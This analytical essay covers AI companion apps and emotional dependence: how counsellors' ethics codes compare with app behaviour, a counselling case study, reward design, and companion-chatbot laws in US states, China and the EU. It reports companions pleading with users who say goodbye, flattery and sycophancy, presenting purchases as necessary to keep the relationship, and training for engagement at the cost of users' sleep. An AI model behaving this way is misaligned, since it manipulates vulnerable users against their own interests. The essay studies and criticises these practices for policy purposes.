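| What is the client told? | Purpose, risks, costs, alternatives, limits of confidentiality and the right to refuse | Two apps reserved the right to use data for "any purpose"; a Character.AI "therapist" promised privacy that the company's policy didn't guarantee |
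| Who supervises? | Peers, ethics committees and licensing boards | Developers test their own models; attorneys general and courts have acted after alleged harm |

The comparison is unfair to the apps in one respect, because it compares what professionals should do with what apps did. Some therapists exploit their clients, and a professional code doesn't show how many. Some apps also behave better than the table suggests. In the audit, the wellness app Flourish never tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. A fair comparison would measure how often professionals and apps pressure people to stay, and nobody has made one.

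The consequences of a violation are easier to compare. A client can complain to a licensing board or a professional association, and the practitioner can lose the right to practise. The user of a companion app can complain to the company, leave a bad review or find a lawyer. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes products such as Character.AI and ChatGPT as having had little or no expert input or monitoring after release. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which noticed and withdrew its sycophantic update, although the company was monitoring its own product.

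Counsellors and companion apps also differ sharply in how they sell. Counsellors may not use the counselling relationship to promote their products in ways that unduly influence vulnerable people. Replika's companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it, but a counsellor would be in serious trouble if she sold a lonely client presents to give her and looked delighted at each purchase.

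Social workers have a professional duty to end services when a client no longer needs them, and a duty not to abandon a client who still does. If they have to interrupt services, they should give prompt notice and help arrange a replacement. AI companion companies have had trouble with both duties. Their characters plead with users who want to leave, and the companies have changed or withdrawn characters that users weren't ready to lose.

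### Whether companion apps should owe any of this

#### Users are not clients

Companies that make companion apps can reply that their users haven't asked for treatment. Someone who opens an app to flirt with a pirate character doesn't want a treatment plan with goals and a review date. Character Technologies described its platform to a court as entertainment, and for many of its users that description is accurate.

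The codes also contain rules that no companion app could follow. Counsellors may not have a romantic relationship with a current client, in person or electronically, or even a personal relationship through social media. An AI girlfriend would break these rules by design. Holding companion apps to every professional duty would abolish them. It would also take away the choice of a user like Arthur, who knows what his companion is, has tried living without it and prefers to keep it. The objection therefore defeats any claim that companion companies owe users everything a counsellor owes a client.

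But some of the reasons for these duties apply outside treatment too. Clients confide in a helper who knows more than they do about how the relationship works and earns money from it. Users of companion apps are in the same position with the app and the company behind it. Bartenders don't provide treatment either, but we would think badly of one who begged a lonely customer not to go home, or who sold a secret after promising to keep it. Companion app companies owe their users at least as much. They shouldn't exploit users' trust or mislead them about who can read their messages, and they should let them leave without a struggle.

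Psychologists who work for these companies may have professional duties that the companies do not. Their code covers professional work such as programme design and organisational consulting, as well as therapy. If an employer's demands conflict with the code, psychologists must explain the conflict, state their commitment to the code and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. A psychologist hired to write farewell messages that play on users' loneliness could therefore face a complaint, even though the company had broken no professional rule. It is less clear how far the code protects app users whom the psychologist never meets.

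#### Paid helpers profit from long treatment too

A counsellor who charges by the session earns more when clients stay, and clients can come to depend on their counsellor. A defender of engagement-driven companion apps might argue that if this is acceptable in counselling, it is also acceptable in an app.

A counsellor can have a much stronger financial incentive to keep each client than a companion company has to keep each user. If she charges $120 a week and needs eight weeks to fill an empty place, ending therapy with one client costs her $960. A company that charges $10 a month would lose that much from one cancellation only if the user would otherwise have stayed for another eight years.

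A therapist with a waiting list loses almost no income when a client leaves, because someone else takes the place the following week. Many practitioners are in this position, since demand for mental health care exceeds supply. An app has no limit on subscribers, so a new subscriber could have joined anyway, and every cancellation is lost income. The company can also test farewell messages on thousands of users and keep whichever one holds them longest, while a therapist has a few dozen clients and no comparable way to learn what makes them stay.

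Profit from long relationships doesn't condemn companion apps, as the objection says, but the objection is a poor reason to leave them alone, because the professions responded to the same conflict by adopting duties. Social workers must watch for conflicts of interest, tell the client about them and resolve them in the client's favour as far as possible, even if this means ending the relationship. If these duties often fail, they should be enforced better, and a business with the same conflict of interest still needs them.

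A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy observed in 2026 that a model can have a full record of a patient's sessions and yet have "nothing at stake in what happens next". This is true of the model, but the company that runs it may gain or lose a subscriber. A good therapist has a licence and a reputation at stake as well as money, and often cares about what happens to the client.

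#### The norm protects the choice of a companion

Client self-determination can also count in favour of the apps. If practitioners must respect clients' choices and keep their own values out of the work, this includes a client's choice to love a chatbot.

This objection still holds for practitioners. A counsellor who finds AI relationships pathetic has no more right to talk a client out of one than out of her religion. Under the counsellors' code, he also shouldn't refer her to someone else merely because the relationship offends him.

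The norm of self-determination doesn't excuse the companies, though. A doctor can respect a patient's decision to smoke without approving of how the manufacturer designed the cigarettes. Similarly, a counsellor can respect a client's wish to keep her AI companion and still object to the notifications it sends her at midnight. The companies can also hardly appeal to self-determination while their characters pressure people who have decided to leave.

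### Apps sold as support or therapy

The argument that users aren't clients weakens as an app promises more, because the impression people get matters as well as the contract they signed. Counsellors who give advice through the media, including through apps, must already take reasonable precautions so that nobody is encouraged to infer that a professional counselling relationship exists.

A game company that offers romantic stories owes its users honesty and an easy way to leave. A company that advertises relief from loneliness invites people to rely on it for their well-being, so it should also find out whether users become less lonely, tell them the results and direct them to other help when the app isn't enough. A company that claims its app provides therapy should accept nearly all of a therapist's duties. It should make a qualified person answerable for what the app does and aim to help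 users until they no longer need it. The app also shouldn't flirt with users, because the ban on romance between counsellors and clients would rule out a product that acts as both romantic partner and therapist, even if many subscribers wanted both.

Companies could try to avoid this duty by labelling their products as entertainment. The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory describes a gap between what developers say chatbots are for and how people use them, and warns that some products claim to offer therapy or to hold a licence without any clinical validation. The duty should therefore depend on a product's label, what the company leads people to rely on, and what it knows about their use. Use alone can't be enough to create the duty, since people will confide in almost anything that answers. For example, the maker of a cookery assistant doesn't take on the duty because one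 user tells the assistant about his divorce.

Characters that users create are harder to judge. If a user publishes a "therapist" character on Character.AI, the company itself hasn't claimed that the character is a therapist. But it runs the model, hosts the character and can search its catalogue for the word "therapist", so it is much better placed than anyone else to correct that impression.

An app that takes on more of the duty also has a better claim to people's trust. The advisory reports preliminary evidence that some apps built for mental health reduce symptoms of stress, loneliness or depression, but it finds too few large, high-quality trials even for these. Psychiatrists appear to want such evidence before the apps reach patients. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychiatric Association, 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps and 77% supported requiring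 clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for AI therapy apps.

### What professional bodies advised in 2025 and 2026

The American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory recommends against using chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified practitioner, but accepts that they may be useful alongside one. It advises psychologists to ask patients about their chatbot use without waiting for them to mention it, help them set boundaries, and check regularly what advice they have received. A socially anxious patient, for example, might rehearse introductions with a chatbot but should then practise them with people.

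One of the advisory's concerns is that chatbots tend to agree with users, whereas therapists learn when to support a patient and when to challenge them. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that experts consider the design of AI chatbots "antithetical" to mental health care. That judgment seems too sweeping, because the caring companion in De Freitas's experiments temporarily relieved loneliness, but it fits a chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel.

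The advisory also lists signs of over-reliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding its use and spending excessive time with it. These are reasonable prompts for a conversation but a poor test for dependence. People may hide a companion out of embarrassment, and "excessive" time is hard to judge without a standard. It is more informative to ask whether they have tried to cut down and whether they still get anything out of the conversations.

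The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 US psychologists in April 2026 and released the results that June in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. More than three quarters said patients were discussing AI in therapy. Some 22% had patients who used chatbots for friendship, and 13% had patients who used them for intimate relationships. 36% said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot.

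These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. A psychologist with forty patients would count towards the 36% even if only a few of them seemed dependent. The completion rate was 6.3%, so psychologists with strong views on chatbots may have been more likely to answer. The survey shows practitioners are seeing such cases, but it doesn't measure how common dependence is.

About 54% of psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, although 93% had concerns about certain patients. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% had noticed patients using them to reinforce healthy coping skills. The association's guide for the public, released with the survey, advises people to ask chatbots to challenge their thinking and to limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, work or social life.

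Other advice from these two years is similar. Cohen (2026), a therapist writing in *Psychiatric Times*, recommends approaching clients' use of AI with curiosity and helping them set boundaries. *Patient-Provider Considerations* (Trainum, 2025), a set of slides from the American Psychiatric Association, listed informed consent and "parasocial relationships", or one-sided bonds, among the matters to consider with patients. The psychotherapy society's work group stressed that its guidance was neither official policy of the American Psychological Association nor a practice guideline.

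Chatbots compete with these associations' members for people's time and money, which is a reason to treat the associations' warnings with some caution. But asking patients about their chatbots doesn't cost the patients anything, and the associations could have served their members' interests better by recommending that people not use chatbots at all.

### A client who talks to a companion for four hours a night

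Nadia, 41, has been seeing a counsellor since her divorce because she feels low and is always tired. In their fourth session, she mentions that she talks to an AI companion from nine until one every night. She gets up at half past six, so she sleeps at most five and a half hours. She loves the conversations and wants to continue.

The counsellor first needs to find out what the companion does for Nadia. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Wright, of the American Psychological Association, gives the example of a client who turns to a chatbot to meet needs that a marriage doesn't, or to avoid difficult conversations with a spouse. The psychiatrist Tom Insel adds that discussing AI can bring out things a client might not otherwise tell a therapist. Nadia says that she and her husband used to sit down together at nine o'clock. The house is very quiet now, and the companion asks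 about her day.

The counsellor privately thinks that spending 28 hours a week with a chatbot is a sad way to live, but he should keep his own judgement of what makes a good life out of the plan. If he is tempted to suggest more sessions as a replacement, he should also be honest with himself about whether money is part of the reason.

But Nadia also came to him because she wanted to be less tired, and she has said that she misses her friends. He can respect her wish to keep the companion and still point out that it seems to conflict with these other wishes, which is part of helping her clarify her goals. If he avoided the subject so as not to seem judgemental, he would leave her to deal with the conflict alone.

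The counsellor should also tell the client some facts she may not know. Many apps earn more when people come back, some characters try to keep users talking when they say goodbye, and the company may keep what she writes. He doesn't know whether her app does these things, so he should suggest that she read its privacy policy and notice how it responds when she says goodnight. He should present this as information for her to consider and not exaggerate the risks to frighten her into leaving, which would be manipulative even if the app is too.

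They might then agree on an experiment. For two weeks, Nadia stops using the app at eleven, which leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep. Each morning she writes down how she slept, whether she kept to the limit and how she feels. On two evenings she rings a friend before opening it. She chooses the hour and the friend, and she can change either.

If she keeps to the limit easily and feels less tired, the late nights were probably a habit, and she may be happy with two hours of conversation. If she keeps to it but sleeps no better and finds the last two hours lonely, the companion may be doing her more good than harm, and the counsellor should look for another cause of her tiredness. If she wants to stop at eleven but keeps going until one, night after night, and enjoys it less and less, she has good reason to think she is dependent, and cutting down can become a goal of the counselling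 if she agrees. Two weeks is a short time and a divorce is a hard period, so none of these results would be conclusive.

He shouldn't press her to delete the app at once. It may be her main source of comfort for now, and the advisory recognises that some vulnerable people have no other outlet where they feel safe. They would do better to build up other support before she gives up the app, if she ever decides to.

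Nadia may also refuse the experiment. She is an adult, she understands what she is likely to lose, and she isn't in immediate danger, so the counsellor has no grounds for overriding her. He can ask to return to the subject in a month and keep helping her with the rest of the plan. If months go by and the counselling itself no longer helps, he should raise ending it and suggest other services. He shouldn't threaten to end counselling to make her give up the companion.

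The answer would change if the companion began encouraging Nadia to kill herself and she had a plan. The risk would then be serious and immediate, and the counsellor could contact others without her consent, telling them only what they needed to know. The case would be less clear if she drove a school bus and had twice nearly fallen asleep at the wheel. The danger to the children would be grave and foreseeable, and it would recur every morning she drove. The counsellor should first urge her not to drive until she has slept, and consult a colleague the same day about whether he must warn her employer. In both cases he would be acting on the danger, and Nadia would still decide whether to keep the companion.

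## Design changes and laws meant to limit dependence

Nadia's counsellor can help her manage her use of a companion app, but he can't change the app itself. Its developer can, and lawmakers can require it to. Design changes and laws can address the model's training objective, the chatbot's behaviour, the controls users have, and what the company pays when it causes harm.

Most laws on companion chatbots began with disclosure and suicide prevention. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared twelve US state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all of them require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Neither duty deals with dependence, since someone can know that a companion is software, never think of suicide and still be unable to stop using it. Newer rules in Connecticut, New York and China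 go beyond these two duties.

### What the model learns to aim for

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding replies for the messages that follow them. A developer could ask a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had spent that time in the app, then train a reward model to predict their answers. It could combine this with a score for engagement:

*R* = (1 − *w*)*E* + *wG*,

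where *E* is the predicted chance that the user continues, *G* is the predicted chance that they are glad the next day, and *w* is the weight on *G*. The table returns to the user who has to be at work at seven, with the same values of *E* as before and invented values of *G*.

| Candidate reply | *E* | *G* | *R* if *w* = 0.25 | *R* if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
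| "Good night! Tell me how it went." | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| "Before you go, what are you most worried about?" | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| "Already? There's something I've been wanting to tell you." | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The app sends the last reply when *G* has no weight, asks about the user's worries when the weight is 0.25, and lets the user go to bed only when the weight is 0.5. A company that used a weight of 0.25 could therefore truthfully advertise that it trains for users' considered judgement, even though its app would still keep them up.

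The evidence for relying on users' next-day answers is indirect. Chai improved retention more by avoiding replies that users rejected than by training for length, and training BlenderBot on signs of joy made it less unfriendly, but both signals came from within the conversation. Next-day answers can also mislead, because someone whose companion praised them for dropping a friend may be glad the next morning but regret it a year later.

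*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that regulators require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics such as time spent and return visits, but it doesn't test the proposal. A general assistant could probably do this easily, because the paper puts emotional support at about 3% of interactions on platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude. A companion app would have to exclude most of its conversations from those metrics, so its developer would need a different measure of success.

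Of the laws, China's rules on human-like interactive services come closest to regulating what companion apps are optimized for. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 10 forbids providers from making services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Few companies would put such a goal in writing, and the article doesn't mention session length, which is what developers have actually trained for. But services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must give regulators a safety assessment that covers how long people use them.

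California considered a more direct rule. An early version of SB 243, the state's companion chatbot bill, required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a California Senate analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill still required operators to prevent engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains neither clause. It requires disclosure, a suicide protocol and some protections for minors, but does not address dependence. A follow-up bill, SB 300, included measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence when it cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

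Connecticut and New York restrict training for engagement only where it conflicts with their other rules. From January 2027, Connecticut will forbid operators to optimise minors' engagement in ways that disregard its other protections for minors. New York will forbid outputs that put engagement above a companion's safety guardrails. Under both laws, a company like Chai could still train for longer conversations if the resulting replies broke none of the other rules.

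### How the chatbot behaves

A developer can also make the default companion less relationship-seeking, so that it doesn't claim to have feelings or to need the user. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this, since cold chatbots were as helpful as warm ones and left people less sad at the end. But warmth accounts for much of the relief from loneliness, so a cold default would relieve it less.

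A companion might avoid this by staying kind without seeming needy. It could comfort a user by saying "That sounds like a hard day" but avoid lines like "I was so lonely without you," which put the user in the position of comforting it. The UK trial varied friendliness and claims of emotion together, so it doesn't show whether removing the claims alone would be enough.

Clean endings are easier to design. When the user says goodbye, the companion sends one friendly reply with no plea, hook or question, and the app sends no notifications until the user returns. Flourish already handled goodbyes this way. The farewell experiment suggests this would save users about a minute at each goodbye. It would respect the user's decision to leave, but it would do little to help someone who reopens the app ten minutes later.

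#### Connecticut's eight techniques

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, contains the most detailed list of behaviours that could foster dependence. If operators know or have reason to believe that a user is under 18, they must take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a companion from manipulating the user into staying longer by:

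- prompting the user to turn to it for emotional support or companionship
- praising the user excessively
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- isolating the user from family or friends, or fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence"
- encouraging the user to keep things from a parent or another trusted adult
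- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user return often
- presenting a gift or purchase as necessary to keep the relationship.

Several of these techniques closely match what researchers have found in companion apps, especially the pleas when users say goodbye. But the ban covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". If a model pleads because it learned to from romantic fiction, its developer can argue that nobody intended the plea to prolong the conversation. Industry standards may also be too weak to help much, since most of the audited companion apps tried to keep users from leaving after some goodbyes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act doesn't fully define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

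#### New York's twelve features

New York's new law mostly regulates what a chatbot produces, which avoids the problem of intent. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to minors. It bars much of the behaviour that might produce dependence, though it doesn't use that word. The barred behaviour includes flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and claims to be human, to have emotions or to have a personal relationship with the user. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

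These rules are broad. The ban on suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, real or fictional, appears to cover even harmless uses, such as a 16-year-old practising Spanish with a chatbot that plays a waiter. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), said that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

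New York also bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends capping chatbots' memory in emotionally supportive conversations for users of all ages, because memory makes a chatbot feel familiar and speeds up attachment.

The UK trial, in which memory had little effect on users, gives only weak support for such a cap. The cap could also make a chatbot less safe. If a girl says on Monday that she has been making herself sick after meals, the law bars the chatbot from using this information when she asks for a diet plan on Tuesday, even to protect her.

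#### Rules that also cover adults

China's rules apply to adults as well as minors. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Read literally, this wouldn't protect someone who depends on a companion but whose relationships are undamaged. Article 19 is clearer, requiring the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbidding it from obstructing them by continuing the conversation. The rules also forbid virtual partners and relatives for all minors.

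The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Regulators needn't prove intent if the technique has that effect. But it must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and half an hour of lost sleep would probably not qualify. The article separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it is unclear whether loneliness counts. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act covered addictive design and could lead to rules for apps that Article 5 doesn't cover.

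#### Testing for the behaviour

These rules will work only if someone can detect violations. INTIMA, a benchmark that Hugging Face researchers published in 2025, uses 368 prompts to check whether a model's replies encourage companionship or maintain boundaries. Developers could use it alongside EUDAIMONIA.

Liao and colleagues and Williams and colleagues found that some harmful behaviour appears only in longer conversations or with susceptible users, so testing with single prompts can miss much of it. A test of compliance with Connecticut's law would therefore need long conversations with varied simulated teenagers, including lonely ones, each ending with the teenager trying to leave.

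A test of whether a companion pleads with users when they say goodbye would also need many attempts. If a companion pleads at one goodbye in a hundred, a test with 100 goodbyes has a 37% chance of finding no pleas (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If users say goodbye to that companion a million times a day, it will plead about 10,000 times a day.

### What users can control

The simplest control is a reminder to take a break. Four laws require reminders, but they differ on which users must receive them and what the messages must include.

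| Law | Who gets a reminder | How often during continuous use | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Every three hours | Taking a break, and that the chatbot isn't human |
| New York, 2025 law | Everyone | Every three hours | That the user isn't talking to a human |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Everyone, if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Every hour for minors, every three hours for adults | That the user is talking to an AI |
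| China | Everyone | Every two hours | Watching the time |

New York's law also requires a notice when a conversation starts, though not more than once a day (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). Its other main requirement is a protocol for suicide and self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Connecticut lets companies display a permanent notice instead of repeated ones. In China, providers must also show users with signs of excessive dependence a pop-up reminding them that they are talking to an AI.

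Between nine and one, Nadia would get no break reminder in California because she is an adult. In New York, the app would remind her at midnight that her companion isn't human, which she already knows. Only China's law would have the app remind her of the time, at eleven, when she had planned to stop. Someone who uses an app for two hours a day over several visits might never see a reminder under any of these laws.

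There is little direct evidence on whether reminders reduce companion use. Disclosures had little effect in the experiments on e-books and agreeable chatbots, so reminders that a chatbot isn't human are unlikely to reduce dependence much. Reminders about time could work better, because a user absorbed in a conversation may not know how late it is.

There is better evidence for limits that people set for themselves, although it comes from social media. In an experiment with about 2,000 US smartphone users, published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The tool reduced their use of those apps by about 16%, even though most could postpone a limit when they reached it. A companion app could offer a similar tool, along with a delay, such as a two-minute wait to reopen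 a chat after bedtime, to give users who want to sleep time to reconsider. But users may find it harder to shut out a companion than a feed if they expect the companion to feel hurt.

Stricter proposals take some of the choice away from users. A paper by Jonas Raedler and colleagues, summarised in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025), recommends time limits like those in gambling and compulsory screening of users for vulnerability. Screening could direct people to help, but it would also give a company a list of its most vulnerable users, and experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to exploit such information. Screening could also shut out lonely people who benefit from a companion.

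Letting users choose a chatbot's persona is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because many people prefer an agreeable one. They might choose differently if the app first asked what they wanted from a conversation, such as company, practice talking to people or help getting to bed, and followed their answer until they changed it in the settings.

Users also have little control over whether a company changes or withdraws their companion. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies that sell AI subscriptions to tell customers in writing whether the company may restrict or remove features or reduce their quality. China requires providers to give notice before closing a service, or as soon as possible if they can't give it in advance. A warning gives users time to save their chats and say goodbye, but neither rule lets them keep the companion.

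### What companies have to pay

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the law has no rule about dependence, so a user whose only injury is dependence would struggle to find a violation to sue over. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the companion rules. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation of the state's new law and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

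China's fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $15,000 for serious cases and $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. Before its bankruptcy sale, Character.AI earned $30,000 in about four hours. Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop offering a service, which is a much stronger threat. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks the ban on manipulation risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

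#### Fines and complaints so far

Regulators have mostly acted on problems that are easier to prove than dependence. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. Mills reports that the authority cited inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data and a lack of transparency. A company could fix all three problems and still sell a companion that users find very hard to leave.

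In January 2025, three advocacy groups filed a complaint against Luka with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. According to Mills, they allege that Luka used fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics that exploited users' vulnerabilities. This complaint concerns dependence more directly, but its claims are allegations, not findings by the FTC. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

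#### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that the app's design contributed to her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the alleged defects lay in its design and not in the ideas its characters expressed. The company had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

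Character.AI and Google settled the case and several others in January 2026, before any jury could decide whether the design had caused the harm. Mills describes five wrongful-death suits, while the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* refers to several lawsuits over minors' use, only some of which involved deaths. The ruling still suggests that families can base a claim on how a companion works, but it was an early decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

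#### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that OpenAI works to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite as evidence the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

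OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update supports the claim that one of its models was sycophantic, but it is much weaker evidence that the company tried to create dependence. Internal documents about what OpenAI hoped to gain from warmer models would be more informative, and the states may obtain them if the cases proceed.

Suits over false safety claims also have a limited effect on design, because a company that loses one can stop advertising its chatbot as safe and leave the chatbot unchanged. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead calls for a legal duty of care, which would generally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If a company's own tests showed that a new version left more users trying and failing to cut down their use, releasing it anyway could violate that duty, regardless of how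 the company advertised it.

Such a duty could discourage companies from running the tests, since a company can more easily deny that it foresaw a harm it never measured. Mandatory assessments would help prevent this. According to ABC News, a law California enacted in September 2026 makes chatbot developers assess the dangers their products pose to children and document what they did to remove them. Independent auditors must then check the developers' work.

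### Speech, adult choice and general assistants

Companies may challenge some of these laws as restrictions on speech. US courts are usually sceptical of laws that restrict speech based on its content, and New York's ban on personal opinions and flattery in chats with minors does this quite directly. A company could argue that its character should be allowed to beg a user to stay, just as a novelist may write a character who begs the reader not to close the book. One answer is that an app can detect when the user is leaving and plead at that moment, which a book can't do.

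Rules about conduct should be easier to defend. A law that requires a working exit button or a simple way to cancel a subscription leaves companies free to express any idea. Connecticut's ban on presenting a purchase as necessary to keep a relationship is also close to ordinary consumer protection, because it concerns how a company makes a sale.

The objection that adults should be free to choose has already shaped US law, where the strictest rules protect minors and adults mostly get notices and suicide protocols. 辛 (2026) compares the US and Chinese approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and argues that American law lets users decide what form an artificial relationship takes and intervenes only in extreme cases, while China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and tried to protect their social relationships. The American approach leaves Arthur free to keep his companion but gives Tom almost no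 help with leaving his. China's approach might help Tom, but it has already taken away companions that other users wanted to keep.

Age alone is also a crude measure of vulnerability. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, criticises China's rules for relying on it and proposes taking users' mental state into account. That would fit the evidence better, since a bereaved adult may be at greater risk than a contented teenager, but it would require companies to collect far more sensitive information. A rule that companions must let people end a conversation avoids this problem because it can apply to everyone, and hardly any adult would choose a companion because it argues when they try to leave.

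Under New York's new law, protections for minors can also affect adults. Operators must restrict every user until they have checked the user's age, so adults who don't verify their age get "the child's version" (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Ticking a box to confirm you're an adult isn't enough. But companies must delete the information they collect for the check and offer at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them.

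Rules limited to companion apps would miss most people who seek emotional support from AI, since most of them use general assistants. New York's 2025 law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. OpenAI could plausibly argue that this excludes ChatGPT. SB 243 is broader, covering chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempting only those used solely for purposes such as customer service or research. New York's 2026 law is the broadest, covering nearly any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation.

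China's rules exclude question-answering services and work assistants, but only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. When the government published its draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text still leaves room for dispute over an assistant that someone uses for spreadsheets and also confides in.

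McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Some exemptions are sensible, because a tax assistant shouldn't need a policy on romance. But a lonely teenager can become attached to a homework assistant. Lawmakers could base the rules on how a chatbot behaves, whatever its maker calls it. Any chatbot that remembers users and claims to care about them would then have to let them leave without pleading with them to stay.
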